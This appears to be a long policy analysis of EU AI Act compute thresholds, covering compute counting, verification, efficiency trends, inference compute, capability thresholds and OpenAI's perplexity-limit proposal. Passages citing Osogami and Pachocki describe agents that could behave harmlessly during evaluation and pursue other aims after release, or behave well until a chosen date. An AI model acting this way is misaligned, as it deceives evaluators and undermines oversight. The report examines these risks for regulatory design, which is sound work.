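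Developers can merge trained models by combining their parameters, for example by averaging them, with very little computation. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the merged models. Merging two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would thus produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it were no more capable than either. The total is less clear when the models share pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains one model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two fine-tuned versions with 10^23 FLOP each, and averages them. Counting the shared pre-training once gives 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting it twice gives 1.22 × 10^25. Counting it once makes more sense, since the developer performed those operations only once, but the annex does not cover this case.

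A developer can also enlarge a model by using its trained parameters as part of a larger model and then training the larger model. This technique, called model expansion, takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The Commission counts the compute used to train both the original model and the expanded one.

### Proposed remedies

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, proposed ways of dealing with such techniques before the Commission issued its Guidelines. The Commission's rules only partly overlap with these proposals.

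| Technique | Remedy proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos | Position in the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | Original providers count all of it; other companies become providers above about a third |
| Distillation and similar methods | Apply the duties whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold, or lower the threshold about tenfold | Neither adopted |
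| Model expansion | Count it, and lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Counted, but with no lower threshold |
| Extra computation when a model is used | Convert it into an equivalent amount of training compute and add that to the total | Not adopted |

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a cutoff of 15% additional compute to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, from retraining labelled as fine-tuning. They based the cutoff on the smallest increase in compute that would reliably improve a language model. In the published scaling results they used, a model's prediction error on new text is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The error also varies by about 1% by chance, so they required a fall of 2%, which takes 14.4% more compute, and rounded that up to 15%. They aimed the proposal at the US executive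 order, which has since been revoked, because the EU already counted fine-tuning.

By the same formula, a modifier that used a third of the original compute would reduce the error by about 4%, so the Commission's criterion for modifiers requires a change well beyond the smallest detectable one. However, both limits can miss large improvements, because the formula describes general training, and well-chosen fine-tuning can improve a model much more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved a language model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of its original compute, far below either limit. The case for a high limit is mainly administrative, since Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024.

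Their proposal on distillation would have changed more. They worried that a developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model below the threshold. Applying the duties to every student of a large teacher would prevent this, but it would also cover very weak students. They instead proposed that the EU lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP for distilled models, assuming that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten.

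The evidence for a tenfold saving in compute is mixed. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT that needed about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, a student of a small Llama 2 model that needed a fiftieth of its teacher's. But a student that needs less compute is not necessarily as capable as its teacher. They also present a comparison of language models at equal performance, in which the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The savings of about tenfold at equal performance come from reinforcement learning experiments. The Commission did not reduce the threshold. There is a good case for some reduction, though one smaller than tenfold would be easier to justify.

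Researchers found savings of 20% to 76% from model expansion, depending on the method. A provider that counts both stages, as the Commission requires, can therefore still have a more capable model than expected for its total training compute.

### Checking a declared figure

The two formulas use different records, so the AI Office could first check a provider's figure by comparing its chip-hours with its parameter and token counts. If a provider claimed 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, its records should show about 3.7 trillion training tokens, or 16,000 H100s running for between two and three weeks. The AI Office can formally request these records, but a provider willing to falsify one figure could falsify them too.

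Independent checks would have to come from the hardware or its operator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU and US rules relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. Ansari reviewed the engineering literature on 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI chips and, without running new tests, rated each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

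Billing records are probably the most useful deployable way to check a compute total. Cloud companies already track which chips a customer rents, how many and for how long, which is most of what the chip-based formula requires. These records do not cover developers that own their data centres, and no single cloud company can see what a customer runs elsewhere. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been hidden by splitting it into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP. Companies have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

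Software can also detect AI training from the outside, using power and network use. In one set of tests, it was 95% accurate across ten types of model. Nobody tried to disguise a training run in those tests, and accuracy falls when a developer splits the work among several cloud companies. A data centre's electricity use is a cruder sign, because climate simulations and other scientific computing can look similar. Ansari found no published figures on how often this would produce false alarms. Inspectors could also visit data centres, which would require no new technology but a lot of labour.

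More direct methods will take longer to become available. A chip could count its own operations and report the total in a form its owner could not alter. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Alternatively, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector could repeat short stretches to confirm that they lead from one copy to the next. The protocols for this are at an early stage. Some chips have secure areas that can certify what they have computed, but they cannot yet do this for work spread over many chips, which is how developers train large models.

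How secure any EU hardware checks need to be depends on who is expected to cheat. Ansari argues that checks on commercial companies can be defeatable, as long as evading them costs more than complying. For regulators dealing with cooperative companies, Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters and keeping the more secure designs for treaties between states that distrust each other.

The Commission's rules for counting training compute depend on what the operations were for, so even a perfect count showing that a company performed 5 × 10^25 operations in a year would not give the figure the AI Act requires. Compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the data is discarded, but compute used for a failed experiment does not, and the two may look the same in hardware records. Those records could establish an upper limit on a provider's total and expose a large undeclared training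 run. To work out the total, the AI Office would still need the developer's account of what each run contributed to the model.

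## How well does training compute track capability and risk?

A compute threshold makes sense only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. When governments adopted the first thresholds in 2023 and 2024, researchers already disagreed about how strong that tendency was and how long it would last. Developers have since learned to get much more capability from the same compute, and some have published figures that help settle the disagreement.

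### The debate in 2024

Heim and Koessler describe a chain from training compute to risk. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. More capable models tend to bring greater risk, because people can misuse them for worse things and more people come to depend on them.

The connection between compute and loss, a model's prediction error, is the most regular, and researchers have described it with formulas called scaling laws. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used for their fine-tuning limit, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 29%.

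Loss predicts capability less well. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, even larger models did better again. Scores can also jump while loss falls smoothly, for example when answers to mathematics problems are marked only as right or wrong. Risk is even harder to predict, because it also depends on things outside the model, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

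Heim and Koessler still wanted to use training compute as the first filter, because it is known early and easy to check. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute to stay below it gets a weaker model unless its methods improve. They expected better methods to loosen the relationship between compute and capability only gradually.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is weak and changing, so a threshold could soon be obsolete. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she also objected that thresholds ignore techniques that improve a model's results during use. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised real difficulties but had misjudged what thresholds are for and misdescribed the laws that contain them.

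Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy, and cite Hooker in support. The two sides disagreed about whether it would remain good enough to sort models, and for how long.

### The same capability for less compute

Hooker's prediction of change has held up well. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability first takes C₀ operations to produce, then after t years it takes:

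C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

| Years later | FLOP needed for a capability that first took 10^25 | FLOP needed for a capability that first took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At this rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold about every 15 months. After three years, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the threshold the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model.

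A fixed threshold can then cover ordinary models while missing more capable ones. Suppose one company trains a model in 2026 with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods from 2024. The model is ordinary for 2026 but above the EU threshold. Another company uses the newest methods and only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. After two years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, that run is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP with 2024 methods, so the second model is probably far more capable than the first.

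The sixfold figure is an average and may not apply equally to large and small runs. Many new methods help little at small scale and more as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a design that activates only part of a model for each token might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four in one of 10^25. If real methods behave like this, the table overstates how quickly small developers can reproduce what the leading companies have done. The required compute would still fall, and even a threefold yearly gain would cut it ninefold in two years.

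### Kaplan's figures for Claude

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

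*backslashN's Shortform* (forum user backslashN, 2026) quotes a further remark from the post, that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. It also reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the figure includes training done after pre-training. This matters for the comparison with EU law, which also counts that later training.

A threshold at 10^26, which several US laws use, would therefore miss most of the 2026 models from one of the world's leading developers. The EU's threshold does better, but Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show by how much. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold, would fit the description "considerably less", but so would one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

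"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed that training the Opus 4 models took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, and he cut that to 25,000 after the disclosure. Outsiders often have only such guesses, which is a good reason to make providers report their training compute.

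Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pre-training. On an Anthropic index that combines many capability tests, they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than OpenAI's o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not run all the tests under the same conditions, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between the two OpenAI models is harder to dismiss.

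These results count against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute. They gave that advice because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. They accepted that later improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they expected pre-training to remain critical and thought later stages were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Under their rule, the three Sonnet models would probably have had similar totals despite their different abilities. The EU's broader count at least includes the operations that produced the difference. But it counts pre-training and reinforcement learning operations equally, although nobody has shown that each adds the same amount of capability.

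### How many models are above the threshold?

The number of models above a threshold determines how much work the regulator has. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported as exceeding 10^25 FLOP. They also knew of a few others that exceeded it according to outside estimates. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which takes both numbers from Epoch AI's estimates.

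Kumar and Manning then forecast the numbers to the end of 2028. They started with the total compute that the world would spend on AI and worked out how many models it would produce:

- They assumed that total compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from a study of chips and data centres and 6.3-fold from past training runs, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
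- They assigned 40% of the compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes to running models and to research.
- They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found in 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023.

The 2023 data illustrate the last step. The largest model that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Models within a factor of ten of it used 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP in total, or 90% of all training compute that year. If those models averaged 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, there would have been about six of them. Kumar and Manning made similar calculations for later years, varying the uncertain quantities to get a range.

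| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. The AI Office would not have to supervise all of them, since developers offer some models only outside the EU. On the other hand, the database leaves out less prominent models, and the forecast doesn't count companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model.

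The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable so far, and Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months is consistent with it. The forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Epoch AI's Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That growth is close to what Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry, yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26. Anthropic seems to have used much of the extra compute for something other than larger released models. The starting count of two is also uncertain if public estimates for other companies are as inflated as Kaplan says those for Claude have been.

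### Compute spent when a model is used

Developers and users can also improve results after training by using more compute for inference, which means running the trained model. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. Neither method changes the model's parameters or adds to its training compute.

Inference compute can differ enormously between users. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Making 100 attempts at the same question, each 10,000 tokens long, takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times as much. Extra attempts help most when it is easy to tell which one succeeded. This is true of breaking into a computer, so extra inference can matter for abilities that worry regulators.

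Ansari suggests that a capability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The numbers are illustrative, but the second model would be well below the EU threshold. Ansari identifies two other ways capability has moved beyond training. One is connecting a model to tools, memory and outside data so that it can work as an agent. The other is compressing a capable model until it runs on ordinary consumer hardware, where no cloud company can observe it.

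Ansari concludes from this that training compute no longer determines capability for the most advanced models. That is true, but Heim and Koessler never claimed that compute alone determines capability. They also cite evidence that some techniques applied after pre-training work better on larger models, so training compute would still matter for a developer that relies heavily on inference.

The EU's compute presumption does not count inference compute, and the Commission did not adopt Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to convert inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. Conversion would be awkward anyway, because a model has a single training total, while each user decides how much inference to pay for, and most decide after the provider has had to notify.

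Ansari proposes regulating the use of models as well as their training, and rates 20 mechanisms for doing so. These monitor what people do with a model, verify which model is running and how, or enforce limits on its use. For example, cloud companies could check customers' identities and keep records, as some researchers already propose for large training runs. This would be harder for inference, because a training customer rents thousands of chips for months, whereas inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. Another mechanism is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

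Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms build on technology that large providers already use commercially. This doesn't mean a regulator could rely on them yet, because Ansari's rating covers only whether the underlying technology exists. Ansari assessed its resistance to attack separately. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

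The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. Ansari found none that would be adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in restrictions, though the hosting platform's controls may survive. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines escape those controls too. The mechanisms could therefore add a good deal to the supervision of large commercial services but very little to that of open models. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

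### Raise the threshold, lower it or index it?

The Commission can legally change the 10^25 figure. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that if the law defines the frontier too broadly, it would regulate fairly harmless models unnecessarily. Heim and Koessler give reasons both to raise and to lower a threshold.

The argument for raising the threshold is mainly that training costs are falling. The price of computation for AI has halved roughly every two years, so a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026, which more small companies can afford. Models just above the threshold may also prove harmless. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the cost argument against a US bill drafted by Anthropic that would also set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The bill "will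 eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", he wrote in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Kaplan's figures, published four days after that remark, weaken it. The gap is less than tenfold for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Sacks may be right about the largest models and about the burden on start-ups, but a threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would also exempt some of the world's most capable models.

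Lowering the threshold would keep it at the same level of capability. To cancel out sixfold yearly gains since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the Commission would have had to lower it to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026. That is barely above the threshold for general-purpose models, which at least 201 models had passed by July 2025. Nearly every provider of general-purpose models would then have the strictest duties, and the distinction between the Act's two levels would mostly disappear. A smaller reduction is easier to defend. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten for later improvements to already trained models.

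Legislators could instead use a formula to update the threshold. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35, so the regulator could plan its staffing. Heim and Koessler think the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities already implies a threshold that moves with the most advanced models.

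The weakness of this rule is that one very large run would raise the threshold for everybody. If a company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would become 10^26 and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it, even though they had not changed. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

An index could follow efficiency instead by using effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for better methods. The efficient run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP described earlier would then count as 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw total but much harder to measure. Companies keep their best methods secret, and the factor may differ between companies and between large and small runs. A provider could also dispute the factor more easily than a count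 of operations.

The evidence since 2024 best supports keeping compute only as a first filter. It still separates the few hundred largest models from the many thousands of small ones, at almost no cost and before training ends, but it has become a poor way to rank the models near the top. Heim and Koessler recommend combining it with capability tests, to find the most capable models, and with the number of users, to find the most widely used. These additions are necessary because regulators get no warning about the models a filter misses. In the EU, the main way to catch those models is the Commission's power to designate them.

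Much of the pressure to raise the EU threshold exists because all the systemic-risk duties begin as soon as a model passes it, and the provider has little chance of having them lifted. This places a heavy burden on the provider if the model is harmless. If passing the threshold required only a notification and an initial assessment, and the results determined which other duties applied, the Commission could leave the threshold at 10^25, or even lower it, without burdening small developers much.

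## Could measured capability or estimated risk be the trigger instead?

If regulators use compute only to select models for testing, someone still has to decide which test results should trigger further requirements. A regulator could set that threshold by what the model can do or by how much harm it is likely to cause. Both are much harder to measure than compute.

### Designing a capability threshold

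A capability threshold needs a harmful task, a test that stands in for the task, a pass mark, and a duty that applies when a model reaches that mark. Several developers have written such thresholds into their safety frameworks, their own rules for handling dangerous abilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement among the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on which tasks to cover. All three include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous action.

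Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field, and the help must go beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI may release a model at this level only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

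Nobody can test this directly, because volunteers would have to make a weapon. Evaluators instead use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or harmless procedures that take similar skills. Suppose 200 volunteers with some biology training attempt such a procedure, half with the model and half without it, and the company has set its threshold at a rise of ten percentage points in the success rate. If five people succeed without the model and 15 with it, the measured rise is ten points. But with groups this small, the true rise could plausibly be from about two points to 18, so the company does not know whether the model has reached the threshold.

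The choice of baseline also matters. If a company compared each model only with the one before, five successive models could each add four points without any of them reaching the pass mark, even though together they had added 20. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents this. Raman and colleagues recommend choosing a suitable base case before deciding whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial".

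### Starting from the risk

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set limits on how likely an accident may be, with stricter limits for worse accidents. US and European aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of serious damage to a reactor core once per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate such low rates because they know how often the parts fail. If two pumps fail independently, each once in a thousand uses, they will fail together about once in a million uses.

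The same approach for AI might start from the hypothetical threshold mentioned earlier, under which a model may raise the yearly chance of an attack killing a thousand people by at most one in ten thousand. When the chances are small, the rise is roughly:

ΔR ≈ N × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of attempts each year, p₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and p₁ is the chance with it. The model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in 10,000 if there is one attempt a year, one in 100,000 if there are ten, and one in a million if there are 100. Nobody has good figures for N, and the trial with 200 volunteers could not come close to detecting such small changes.

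In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide on their own whether a company may release a model. They noted that companies had defined their limits in terms of capability and did not seem to use risk thresholds. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates could play a more direct part if they improve.

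This is a sensible compromise. As Raman and colleagues also point out, a capability threshold always implies some tolerance for risk, even if its designers never wrote it down. Even a rough calculation of the risk forces a company to state how many attackers it expects and how many deaths it would accept, and others can then dispute those numbers.

Raman and colleagues wrote their recommendations after 16 AI companies pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They are sceptical of precise estimates for rare catastrophes, which tend to vary widely. They therefore want thresholds with a margin of safety, set through discussion with people outside the companies, and they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting. However, a margin of safety can mean restricting some harmless models. If a ten-point rise is dangerous and the test could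 be wrong by eight points, a cautious company would set its threshold at a measured rise of two points. OpenAI accepted the possibility of unnecessary restrictions in July 2025, when it applied its "High" safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the product had reached that level.

The recommendations also cover discrimination, toxic content and economic disruption. A November 2024 draft covered only capabilities that malicious people could misuse, but it was extended after consultation with experts. Risk thresholds may work better for some of these more ordinary harms than for weapons. A recruitment tool that handles a million applications produces enough data to calculate how often it treats one group worse than another. But that figure would depend heavily on how an employer used the model, so it would be more useful for regulating the tool than for classifying the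 model inside it.

### Why a reassuring test result can be wrong

A successful attempt at a dangerous task proves that the model can do it, but a failure proves much less. The evaluators may have given poor instructions, left out a useful tool or stopped too soon. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. A test on release day also misses any capabilities that later improvements add.

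A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Osogami (2025) warns in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that advanced agents could act harmlessly during evaluation and pursue other aims after release. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running programs or sending messages. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained. If that happens, harmless behaviour in a test will be weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, and evaluators will need other evidence, such as records of what the model does in real use.

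Timing is a further problem for a legal trigger. Evaluators can test partly trained versions, but they cannot test the finished model until it exists, and by then someone could already have stolen it or the company could have used it internally. Forecasting would help only if developers knew which capabilities to forecast. Pachocki writes of the next generation's capabilities that "we may not be testing for them today", in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

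Most of these tests are run by the companies whose products depend on the results. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, objects that this leaves the public relying on "a private company grading its own homework". Outside evaluators do not fully solve the problem. METR, an independent evaluation group, had unusual access when it measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with legal powers could demand the evidence, but it would still have to interpret it.

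### Classifying models by benchmark scores

Article 51 of the AI Act allows for classification by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but the Commission has not chosen any. A single benchmark would soon be useless, because models improve until nearly all of them score close to 100%. Researchers can get round this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

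score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The researchers estimate all three from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. With a equal to one, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, one five units above scores 99.3%, and one six units above scores 99.8%. The benchmark can no longer separate the last two models, but a harder one can. The shared scale makes results from the two benchmarks comparable.

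Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. If the Commission had set a fixed threshold of 150 when GPT-5 came out, every record-setting model since then would have passed it, and many ordinary ones eventually would too. The Commission could instead cover all models within, say, ten points of the best. In June 2026 that rule would have included Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.1, and excluded GPT-5, which had been among the most advanced models ten months earlier. Hacker and colleagues describe this as the "moving target problem", though a rule could avoid it by keeping models classified once they have qualified.

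The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 (range 156.1 to 161.2) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). A threshold of 160 would fall inside both ranges, so OpenAI could argue that neither model had reached it.

A general index measures how advanced a model is, which is only part of what makes it dangerous. A protein model such as ESM3 could not answer most of the questions, so it would get a low score even if it could help someone make a weapon. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to helping identify which general-purpose models are among "the most advanced", which is the comparison Article 51 requires. The Commission could start by publishing a set of tests and a score below which it would normally accept that a model has no high-impact capabilities. Providers whose models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but turned out mediocre would then know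 what evidence to submit.

### Autonomy as the trigger

Osogami proposes regulating agents by how long they may act without human intervention, regardless of how much compute went into them. Osogami argues that a single action is usually easy to check and a few are not much harder, but nobody can be sure about thousands or millions of actions that an agent has planned towards a goal.

In its simplest form, the rule extends the permitted length one step at a time. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, an agent may take T actions in a row. Each extension needs new experience before the next, because the evidence for T − 1 must show "very low" risk, while the rule justifies inferring only "low" risk for T. This keeps the rule from soon allowing sequences of any length. The proposal would prohibit sequences too long for anyone to be confident that their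 risk is low enough.

This has practical advantages over a limit on inference compute. Osogami points out that one run can store results for another to reuse, so it is often unclear where a run begins and ends. Several people can also run copies of the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between inference and training. Actions are easier to observe, and a regulator would not need to monitor everything in the agent's surroundings.

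Counting actions is complicated, however. One command can start a program that carries out a million operations, and a company could stay within the limit by merging many small actions into one. Parallel copies of a model, which also make inference hard to count, could each stay within the limit while together doing something dangerous.

Getting enough evidence is an even bigger obstacle. If 1,000 runs end without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million accident-free runs. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, for which one in a million might still be too high. Osogami also warns that agents can behave well until a chosen date, in which case even three million safe runs would be weak evidence of safety.

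Autonomy still makes sense as one criterion among several, and Annex XIII already lets the Commission consider it when designating a model. It would also be a reasonable trigger for requiring companies that deploy agents to log actions or get human approval for some of them. The same model may take ten actions in one product and 10,000 in another, so its developer cannot know during training how many it will take.

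### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a measured threshold as a limit on developers, a much stronger measure than a duty to test or report. Pachocki suggested on 22 November that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed raising the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, provided developers showed adequate safeguards before passing each one.

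The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For every token in a passage, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)]

This is the pre-training loss discussed in the previous section, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, which on the same assumption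 is a probability of about 50%.

Perplexity has some advantages over the alternatives. It reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations does not. It has also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Because loss follows regular scaling laws, developers can estimate perplexity before a large run.

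Log-perplexity is harder to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160. Their log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.75, so a rule that stops models below 0.8 would stop only the second. An evaluator could probably fix this by running every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

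Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text with a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

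Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the data and called loss "an excellent research tool", but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit. The most important is that it does not measure reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3 but had a loss of about 0.876, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

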